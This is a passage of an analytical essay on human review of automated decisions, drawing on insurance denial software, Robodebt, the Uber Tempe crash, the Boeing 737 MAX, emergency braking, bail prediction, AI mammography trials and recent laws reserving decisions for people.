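Both corruption findings are about misleading other officials, not about sending out false debts. Cabinet relied on departments for information about the proposal, and the Ombudsman relied on them for much of its information about how the scheme worked. The government had removed the officials who checked individual debts, and the people meant to check the scheme as a whole lacked information they needed.

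### How everyone can do their part without deciding

At NaviHealth, the case manager assembled the records and ran the software, and a doctor confirmed the denial. The insurer then stopped paying. The case manager could point to the doctor, the doctor to the case manager's file, and the insurer to its contractor. Nobody had to work out from the patient's condition whether she should go home.

An organisation can turn review into approval without telling anyone to obey the software, by making it easier to agree than to disagree. A case manager who accepted the projected date could move on to the next patient, but one who wanted an extension had to argue for it, and the extension counted towards her total. Under those conditions, staff may follow the software even when they distrust it or know its estimate is wrong, so teaching them about automation bias would not help much.

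Robodebt had the same effect on people outside the government. They could accept a debt by doing nothing, but they had to find old payslips to contest it. The department could then treat their silence as agreement.

### What the records can reveal

Records are better evidence of real review than a written procedure like Uber's, but each of the obvious measures can mislead.

Time per case is the simplest measure of whether reviewers read the files. An average of a second or two is too short for reading them, but a longer average does not show that anyone did. If a doctor approves 99 denials in one second each and spends ten minutes on the hundredth, the average is about seven seconds, which describes none of the cases. An auditor would need to see the time spent on each case and which documents the doctor opened. Even those records would not prove that the doctor read a file, since it can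 stay open while the doctor answers email.

Override rates depend on what counts as an override. According to the former employees, NaviHealth's doctors often rejected case managers' requests for longer stays. A log of disagreements between staff would make those doctors look independent, even though they were restoring the software's discharge date. It is more useful to compare the software's output with the final decision, counting longer and shorter stays separately. NaviHealth told the reporters that it did not know its denial rates, which a company needs to make this comparison.

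Discharge dates are another clue. People recover at very different speeds, so if most patients leave on the projected day, the projection has probably influenced when they leave, though it could also be accurate. To find out, an insurer could withhold the projection from a random sample of its case managers and doctors and see whether their patients still leave on the projected day.

Reversal rates on appeal are easy to misread. Mealey's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026) reports the *Lokken* complaint's allegation that the insurer knows its model "has a 90% error rate". But HIT Consultant (2023) describes the figure as the share of denials reversed when patients appeal. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 stays, ten patients appeal and nine win. The reversal rate is 90%, but the share of all denials that were wrong could be anything from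 about 1% to nearly 100%, because nobody has checked the other 990. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, and the sickest may be too ill to try.

A low reversal rate can also hide errors if the people who hear appeals repeat the original mistakes. UnitedHealth stopped paying for Dolores Millam's care when she had a broken leg and could not put weight on it. The insurer and then an outside reviewer rejected her appeals, but a judge later ordered payment in full. An auditor who looked only at the first two appeals would have counted the denial as correct.

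Managers can also push down the number of appeals. Lynch said a supervisor told her that her patients were appealing too often and asked whether she had found out why. NaviHealth says it asks about appeals to improve its service, not to discourage them. Whatever the intention, staff who have to explain each appeal have a reason to talk patients out of appealing.

Winning an appeal may not protect a patient for long. Gloria Bent twice overturned decisions to stop paying for her husband's care after brain surgery, then lost a third appeal within days. He went home with a fever, and the next morning she could barely wake him. He spent three weeks in hospital with bacterial meningitis. A former case manager said a supervisor had told her to request new records as soon as a patient won, so that the company could start another review. NaviHealth says that repeated denials can have good reasons,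 for instance when someone has installed a ramp at the patient's home. An auditor should therefore follow each patient to the end of their care and check whether their condition or home had changed between denials.

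## Vehicles and aircraft that act faster than a supervisor can

An insurer can give its reviewers more time per file by assigning them fewer files, but the supervisor of a moving car or aircraft may have only a few seconds to step in, whatever the employer does. These supervisors are usually on the loop, meaning they monitor the machine and step in if it fails. Failures are rare, and supervisors are likely to be least prepared when one happens.

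### Why supervisors are weakest when they are needed

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in industrial plants and on flight decks. She argued that designers often automate because they think human operators are unreliable, and then leave the operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate.

One of those tasks is watching. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking in what they are. An alarm can replace the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working.

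Taking over is harder still because skills fade without practice. An expert who has spent months watching a process may overcorrect like a beginner, then struggle to tell whether the machine or their own clumsiness is causing the trouble. Anyone taking over also needs to know what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the operators switched to manual control at night when no managers were present.

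These problems grow as automation improves, because people get less practice at taking over and have less reason to watch. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. About thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields and found that the ironies Bainbridge described remained, although technology had become faster and more reliable.

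She did not think training could solve everything. She wrote that if a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, the response has to be automatic. If no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

### How long it takes to take over

Takeover time usually means the time between a machine's request for help and the person's first steering or braking. In that time the person has to notice the request, look up, understand the situation and choose what to do. At 100 km/h a car covers about 27.8 metres every second, or 139 metres in five seconds, and still has to brake after that.

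In 2019, Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of automated driving and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. Averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from under one second to almost twenty. Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers under no time pressure took between about 2 and 26 seconds. A car designed around the average would leave many drivers too little time. These measurements may also understate how long drivers need, because people in an experiment expect something to happen and because someone can turn the wheel before understanding why.

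UN rules for automated lane-keeping generally give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts bringing itself to a stop. At 100 km/h, the car travels 278 metres in ten seconds. But it can warn the driver only if it detects that the driver needs to take over.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The following timeline comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), in which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

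| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it expected her to go |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and nowhere |
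| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions. It therefore treated a woman walking across the road as a series of new objects, several of them stationary. It also could not assume that a pedestrian might be crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its operators to watch for people doing that, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

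The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to, so that it could check the hazard or Vasquez could take over. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. But the car did not alert Vasquez when the delay began, and it travelled about 19 metres during the delay. By then it could not avoid Herzberg within its braking limits. Uber had not designed the car to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so the car sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually.

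Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved her. The software could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum of 7 m/s². By a rough calculation, if it had started braking at once, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. To avoid hitting her, the software needed to recognise her path sooner or brake much harder.

The car, a Volvo, had factory-fitted emergency braking that might have done both, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the software was driving. Both companies considered the systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, and its braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The real result might have been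 worse, because Volvo assumed perfect sensors and the car was travelling at about the highest speed its pedestrian braking could handle. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy on a closed course, the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. After the crash, Uber solved the radar problem and kept Volvo's system on, which suggests that it could have done so earlier.

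While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez had spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down again 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about a second before impact. Her account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip.

The NTSB calculated that the operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding if she had been attentive. Nineteen minutes earlier, she had taken three seconds to take control after the system warned her that it was disengaging. Someone already watching the road might respond faster, but this time she had no warning. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, which is plausible but not certain.

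Visual Expert, a website on human perception and accidents, argues that this conclusion contradicts the NTSB's own analysis of how badly people supervise automation. The two are partly compatible, since the NTSB can believe both that people supervise badly and that this supervisor was watching her phone. However, the NTSB based its calculation on an attentive driver, and Uber needed to know what a supervisor could do after the car had mostly driven itself for half an hour.

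Uber had made the operator's job harder. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one so that it could put more cars on the road. A tablet had already simplified the second person's work of recording unusual events. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its checks caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez, who received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The division had no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also did that job, without experience in safety management.

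The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency. The NTSB also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The NTSB investigates to prevent accidents, not to assign legal blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

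### Whom prosecutors charged

Prosecutors in Maricopa County had worked with Uber before, so they asked a neighbouring county to decide whether to bring charges. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but gave no reasons in her one-page letter. She also thought the video of the collision probably did not accurately show what had happened, and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

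Clearing Uber removed the conflict of interest, so the case went back to Maricopa County, where prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that her lawyers disputed the account of the phone, saying the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone. If so, her distraction was partly a result of her job. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and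 one job only", which was to watch the road.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike Vasquez, who at least knew what the machine was supposed to do, many pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX did not know that one of its automatic systems existed.

The system, called MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. Boeing wanted the MAX to feel the same to pilots as the previous generation of 737s, according to Fortune (2020). MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. With no second reading to compare, it had no good way to distinguish a dangerously high nose from a broken sensor. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a faulty reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots could not recover. The crashes killed all 346 people on board the two flights.

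Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS failure as runaway trim, a fault in which the tail surface moves without a command from the pilots. They already had a procedure for that, so Boeing did not give them specific training on MCAS, according to the aviation magazine Flying. It also assumed that they would react within about four seconds. But in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, and had found the result "catastrophic". CBS News reports that Boeing noted this in six internal documents over several years but never told the regulator or its customers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft, did not require Boeing to disclose it.

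During development, Boeing employees also asked about MCAS activating repeatedly and relying on a single sensor. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on its investigation includes sections on a plan to downplay MCAS and on Boeing's rejection of an MCAS indicator light.

The pilots in the crashes had several alarms going off at once, so the fault did not look like a simple case of runaway trim. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) addressed this difference between the tests and the actual flights. When the NTSB announced the report, it said FAA guidance let manufacturers make assumptions about pilots' responses without clear directions on how to account for multiple alerts. The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA.

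At first, much of the attention was on the crews. In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that pilots had not completely followed procedures in some cases. There was some evidence that the crews' actions mattered, because on the flight before the Lion Air crash, another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft, cut the power to the trim and landed safely. But Boeing reminded pilots of the procedure after the Lion Air crash, and the Ethiopian crew did cut the power. They could not move the tail surface enough by hand, and when they restored power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

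The investigations shifted attention to the manufacturer and the regulator. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said that the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed they would. According to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*, he also stressed that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions. The report therefore shows that the design relied on bad assumptions, but it does not rule out mistakes by the crews.

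In September 2020 the committee's Democratic majority blamed Boeing's engineers and managers as well as the FAA, and said the crashes were not the result of a "singular failure" (Shepardson, *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*, 2020). One party's staff wrote the report, but the NTSB had already reached similar conclusions about the assumptions. Boeing replied that it had learned hard lessons and that the revised design had gone through more than 375,000 hours of engineering and testing (Insurance Journal, *House Report Slams FAA, Boeing for ‘Horrific Culmination’ of Failures*, 2020). In 2021 US prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA. They also charged one of its former technical pilots, but a jury acquitted him in 2022.

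### The moral crumple zone

Elish compares an operator who takes the blame to a car's crumple zone, because the operator protects the organisation behind the machine as the crumple zone protects the people inside the car. One way to tell whether an operator is in this position is to ask whether many competent, attentive people would have failed in the same seat. If so, blaming the operator hides a problem with the design. The MAX pilots fit this description well. They had to diagnose a system Boeing had told them little about while several alarms sounded, and a Boeing test pilot had already shown how long that could take.

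Vasquez fits it only partly. She looked away from the road when watching it was her main task, and she could probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe if she had been watching. But Uber had already caught 18 operators using their phones, so it had good reason to expect that others would stop paying attention. Blaming her does not require blaming the company less. Yet she was convicted, and Uber was not charged, although it had removed her colleague and switched off the car's factory automatic braking.

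Several things may explain why blame moved up to Boeing but largely stayed with Vasquez. A second MAX crash within five months made it harder to blame one bad crew, and investigators obtained internal documents showing what Boeing had known. The pilots had also died, whereas Vasquez survived and a camera had filmed her looking down. Two cases are too few to tell which of these mattered most.

Before anyone is hurt, a company can check for this problem by putting ordinary supervisors in a simulator for an hour or more, introducing a failure without warning, and measuring how many respond in time. If most of them don't, the company shouldn't count the supervisor as a safeguard, even if intervening is part of the job.

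### Machines that act because the person may not

Bainbridge proposed automatic responses to very fast failures, and there is good evidence that some of these systems work. Automatic emergency braking uses radar or cameras to detect an imminent collision and brakes if the driver does not. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, found that cars with both a collision warning and automatic braking had about half as many front-to-rear crashes as cars without them. Systems that detect pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by about 27%, but made no clear difference on unlit roads at night. People who choose cars with safety equipment may be more careful drivers, which may account for some of the gain, but this seems unlikely to explain a difference as large as half.

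Fighter pilots face a more extreme version of the problem, because they can lose consciousness in a tight turn. In 2014 the US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, on F-16s. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. When it calculates that the pilot has almost no time left to avoid the ground, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and hands back control. In 2016 it pulled a student pilot out of a dive over Arizona after he had blacked out, while his instructor was radioing him to recover. The Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credit the system with saving more than a dozen pilots. It is hard to be sure that each of them would otherwise have crashed, but an unconscious pilot in a steep dive probably would have.

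Requiring the pilot to approve the manoeuvre would defeat the purpose of the manoeuvre. An earlier warning would not help an unconscious pilot either, and it would distract conscious pilots who were deliberately flying low.

In both systems, the person does the continuous work and the machine acts only in a rare emergency. Uber's test car reversed these roles. A computer is much better suited than a person to hours of monitoring, because a person's attention fades.

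MCAS also acted automatically, so removing the person from the immediate decision does not by itself make a system safe. Auto GCAS intervenes briefly and at the last moment, and pilots know about it and can override it. MCAS relied on one sensor, intervened repeatedly, and left pilots to work out what was happening. Pilots most need an override when the system is acting on false information, which is also when its actions will confuse them most.

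False alarms are a problem for any such system. A car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason may cause the crash it was meant to prevent, and drivers or pilots may switch off a system that interrupts them too often. Waiting longer before acting reduces false alarms but leaves less time to avoid a real collision. Uber's one-second delay was meant to manage this trade-off, but it relied on a supervisor who had received no warning.

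### Flying an airliner with one pilot

Airliners carry at least two pilots partly so that each can check the other's work and take over if necessary. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research into whether one pilot could be enough. Under extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. Under single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly the whole trip alone.

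The researchers, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, concluded in 2025 that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that the first arrangement was as safe as today's two-pilot flights in current cockpits. A lone pilot might fall ill or asleep without anyone noticing, and nobody would be there to catch a mistake. Going to the toilet would leave the controls unattended. The resting pilot could come back, but people think and react more slowly for a while after waking. The pilot would also have to find out what had happened in the meantime, a problem that Bainbridge's plant operators solved by arriving early.

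The research does not prove that flying with one pilot is dangerous, but it does mean that those who want to remove the second pilot should have to show that this is safe. Better cockpits might detect a sleeping or ill pilot and do some of the cross-checking. EASA has continued to look at such technology, which could also help crews of two. Flying alone for the whole trip would be harder to justify, because the pilot would have no rested colleague to call and would also have to handle take-off and landing.

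## Which decisions should stay with people

After EASA's research, the burden of proof still rests with those who want to remove a pilot. In medicine, employment and criminal justice, legislators have to decide who bears that burden for each kind of decision, and whether any amount of evidence would justify letting a machine decide alone.

### Criteria for drawing the line

Proposals for which decisions should stay with people tend to rely on the same six considerations: how much harm a wrong decision does, whether anyone can undo it, how much time there is to decide, whether anyone can tell that the decision was wrong, whether it depends on facts or values, and whether the person affected can contest it. The legal scholar Danielle Citron drew on the distinction between facts and values in *Technological Due Process* (2008), where she argued that agencies may automate fixed rules but should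 keep people for decisions that call for discretion. For example, software can apply a speed limit, but deciding whether a parent has taken "reasonable care" requires judgement.

The criteria give quite different results for three decisions:

| Criterion | Emergency braking | Repeat prescription | Prison sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | Can be fatal | Usually minor, occasionally fatal | Years of someone's liberty |
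| Reversibility | None after a crash | Usually good, if someone notices in time | Nobody can give back time served |
| Time available | About a second | Days, unless the tablets have run out | Weeks |
| Detecting errors | Often immediate | Side effects may take months to appear | Very hard, since people disagree about the right sentence |
| Facts or values | Mostly facts, once engineers have chosen a threshold | Mostly facts, plus the patient's preferences | Largely values |
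| Contesting it | Only afterwards | The patient can ask a doctor | The defendant can appeal |

In emergency braking, the lack of time outweighs severity and reversibility. Those two criteria alone would require a person to approve every stop, but no driver can do that in the second available, and waiting for approval would kill people. The EU has required automatic emergency braking on new cars since July 2024.

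Delaying a prescription renewal can also do harm. A doctor who checks every renewal may notice that a patient's kidneys can no longer tolerate a drug. But another patient may run out of blood pressure tablets while waiting and have a stroke, which is no more reversible than kidney damage. Any assessment of how severe and reversible an error would be must therefore cover refusing or delaying a renewal as well as granting one.

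Criminal sentencing looks like the easiest case for keeping a decision with a person, but the case for the judge has to rest mainly on criteria other than hidden errors. Hidden errors, which people often treat as a reason to distrust a machine, make it hard to show that either the judge or the software is accurate. A judge who imprisons someone who would never have offended again doesn't find out, and so cannot learn from the mistake.

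Criminal sentencing combines a forecast with a value judgement. Software might estimate that a man has a 20% chance of committing another violent crime, but somebody still has to decide whether that justifies another year in prison. If legislators set a cut-off in advance, they make that judgement for everyone at once, without hearing from the individual defendant.

### The cost of insisting on a person

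Reserving a decision for people does harm if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Suppose doctors wrongly clear six patients in every 1,000 and software wrongly clears four. A rule that doctors must decide would cause 200 more missed diagnoses for every 100,000 patients, and the patients affected would not know that the rule had harmed them.

The psychologist Paul Meehl provided the first serious evidence for this argument in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He gathered about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, on questions such as who would succeed in training or break parole. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the expert. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) made the same comparison across 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.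 Formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts in 6% to 16%. Experience did not close the gap, and experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, which is a reason not to treat an interview as a sign of good review.

Meehl accepted that people should sometimes override a formula. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this week, someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. But Meehl and two co-authors later reported that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula usually did so too often, which made their predictions less accurate.

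Bail is the best-known example involving liberty. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges there were supposed to consider whether a defendant would return to court. They released nearly half of the defendants the model ranked as the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released did not come back. In a simulation, following the model's ranking would have cut missed appearances by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more missed appearances. The researchers found that the city could do this while also reducing racial disparities.

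These numbers are dated, because the model was simple by current standards and New York rewrote its bail law in 2019. They are also partly guesswork, since nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. The study addressed this by comparing lenient judges with strict ones who handled similar cases, but its main estimates still assume that jailed defendants resemble released ones with similar records. Even if the true gain were half as large, thousands of people would have been in jail because a judge, rather than the model, made the prediction.

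Recent evidence from medicine is more direct. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The system flagged 54.1% of the cancers, while the first radiologist to read each scan flagged 43.7%. Both figures are low because the researchers also counted cancers that appeared during 39 months of follow-up. The system also wrongly flagged slightly more healthy women, 5.7% compared with 4.8%.

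### What the mammography trials tested

In MASAI, the largest randomised trial of AI in breast screening, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. Swedish screening normally uses two. Software decided whether a scan needed one reader or two, and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women.

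The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. They narrowly did so, but they did not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

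Screening with AI also had higher sensitivity, finding 80.5% of cancers compared with 73.8% without AI, while 98.5% of healthy women in both groups correctly got a clear result. The increase in sensitivity is weaker evidence than it may seem, because much of it comes from the way sensitivity is calculated, which is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without. Finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if some of them would never have made a woman ill. The panel thinks this is not the main explanation, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive. That is reassuring, but only longer follow-up can show whether fewer women die.

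In the MASAI breast-screening trial, AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, which is good evidence against always requiring two human readers. The trial can't show what happens when no person reads a scan, because every scan still had at least one human reader.

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial that tested letting software clear low-risk breast scans by itself. Researchers put the scans of 31,301 women through two procedures in parallel. In the first, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the second, the software cleared the low-risk scans, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The second procedure required 63.6% less reading work and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. It also called back 14.8% more women for further tests, an increase above the limit the researchers had set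 beforehand.

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI procedure found 54 cancers that standard reading missed, but missed 24 that standard reading found. The software had classed 11 of those 24 as low risk, so in ordinary use no radiologist would have looked at the scans. The women came to no harm from this because the standard readers read every scan.

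Overall, the AI procedure found 30 more cancers, but this does not show that leaving scans unread saved anyone. A scan that nobody reads cannot yield an additional cancer, so all 54 came from scans that radiologists read with the software's help. If they had read the low-risk scans too, they would probably have found some of the other 11. Leaving those scans unread saved radiologists time. A clinic with plenty of radiologists could use AI and still read everything. A clinic with a six-month backlog might find more cancers by letting the software clear the easy scans, so requiring a person to read every scan there could lead to deaths.

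### What accuracy figures leave out

An algorithm can predict its target accurately and still choose the wrong people if the target is a poor measure of what matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, its scores understated Black patients' need. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients who qualified for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

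The bail study faces a version of this problem. A judge may release a defendant who is likely to miss a hearing so that she doesn't lose custody of her children. Judged by the model's predictions, her release would count as a mistake even though the judge chose it deliberately. Kleinberg and colleagues checked other outcomes, including violent crime, and the gains held up, but they could not check every aim a judge might have. This problem is much smaller in mammography because a biopsy shows whether a woman has cancer, although it doesn't show whether the cancer would have harmed her.

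A poor measure is a reason to fix the measure before automating, which is sometimes possible. It is a reason to leave the decision to a person permanently only when nobody can write down what the decision should achieve. Sentencing comes close, because judges must weigh punishment, public safety and rehabilitation, and people disagree about how much each should count.

Using the same software for many decisions can also make its errors harder to correct. Suppose 200 judges each get 1% of cases wrong, and software that replaces them also gets 1% wrong. The total is the same, but the judges have different blind spots, so someone whom one judge treats unfairly has a reasonable chance of doing better before another. The software will make the same mistake about the same kind of person in every court, so appealing to a second copy of it would be useless.

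A system can also go wrong everywhere at once when conditions change. Researchers ran Google's mammography system at twelve NHS sites without letting it affect patients' care. Its scores were distributed differently from those in the older data, so the cut-offs needed recalibrating. A clinic that relied on the published accuracy when it started using the system would have had the wrong cut-off.

Human errors are correlated too, because judges share training and prejudices. A fault in one model, once found, is also much easier to fix than the habits of 200 judges. The scale of automated decisions therefore seems to justify introducing them gradually, monitoring them and allowing appeals that the same software doesn't decide, more than it justifies reserving the decisions for people.

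Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a democracy, those who judge others should be people who could one day be judged themselves. A judge who sends a man to prison knows what prison would mean to her, and is subject to the same laws. On this view, a machine is the wrong kind of judge even if it makes fewer mistakes. But in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq finds the usual grounds for such a right weak, and suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would often serve people better.

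Huq's position is more persuasive for mammograms and prescriptions, where patients mainly want a correct result. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson are more persuasive on punishment, because a sentence expresses a community's condemnation, and a defendant can reasonably ask that a member of the community deliver it. But if the right to a human decision belongs to the defendant, it is odd to force it on him, since he might gladly waive it if the software would release him and the judge would jail him. For bail, that suggests letting software release people but requiring a judge's decision before anyone is detained.

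### Decisions that legislators have reserved

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The preamble's examples of characteristics that must not be enough by themselves include nationality, number of children, debts and type of car. Police may still use software to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

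This ban goes further than reserving a decision for a person, because an officer may not use the prediction even after reviewing it carefully. The French act of 1978 similarly barred courts from basing rulings on personality profiles. The preamble's reason is the presumption of innocence, under which people should be judged on what they have actually done. That objection would apply even if the predictions were more accurate. But the word "solely" is again a weakness, since police and courts may disagree about how much other evidence is enough. The ban also doesn't stop a detective from forming the same suspicion unaided because of someone's car.

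The Act is less strict for courts. It classes as high-risk those systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, and its preamble adds that the final decision must remain human-driven. Like the GDPR's preamble, this one is not binding in itself.

California reserves a narrower decision for people. Under its Physicians Make Decisions Act, SB 1120, in force since January 2025, a health insurer may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity only if a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues makes the decision. Software may still approve care. This asymmetry fits the criteria, because a wrong approval costs the insurer money while a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment. The European Commission drew the same distinction for bank loans in 1992.

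The act also requires the software to use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only group data. This targets the weakness of tools like nH Predict, although federal law largely displaces state rules for the Medicare Advantage plans that used it. The act's larger limitation is that it specifies who must decide but not how long they must take, so a qualified doctor who signs denials in 1.2 seconds might technically comply.

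On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which applies to dismissals and discipline from July 2027. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* describes it as barring employers from relying only on AI for these decisions. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the main duties apply even when an employer relies "primarily", rather than entirely, on a system's output. A person must corroborate the output. If they can't, or find it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employee must receive written notice that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the output. The employee can also ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

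A duty to corroborate is harder to satisfy with a click than a duty to review, because the reviewer needs a reason to believe the output. According to TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, the reviewer must bring their own evidence. National Law Review describes a less demanding requirement, under which the reviewer may use either the information underlying the output or other material, such as personnel records and witness interviews. Suppose a warehouse system recommends firing a picker for being slow, when in fact the picker's scanner was broken. Checking the scanner log wouldn't reveal the error, because the system calculated the picker's speed from that log. The manager would have to talk to the picker to learn about the fault.

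The act is narrower than the bill of the same name that the governor vetoed in 2025. That bill covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, and protected independent contractors. The new act leaves out contractors, as Colorado's act probably does. Limiting it to dismissal and discipline fits the severity criterion fairly well, though being rejected by software for every job may be worse than being disciplined by it once. The governor also signed AB 1979, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement.

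### Diagnosis without a clinician

US regulators have allowed software to make one diagnosis on its own. In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes without needing a clinician to interpret them. A staff member at an ordinary clinic takes the photographs, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year.

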